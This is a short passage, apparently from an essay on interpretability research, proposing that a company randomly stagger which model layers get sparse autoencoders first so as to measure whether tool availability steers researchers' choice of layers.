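An experiment could avoid some of these problems. The next company to build a suite could randomly choose which layers get the widest selection of SAEs in the first release, then add the rest six months later. Ten models with dozens of layers each would provide hundreds of cases. If later papers mostly studied the layers favored in the first release, the availability of SAEs would be influencing what researchers study, at least in their choice of layers. The delay would inconvenience some users but cost the company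 almost nothing.
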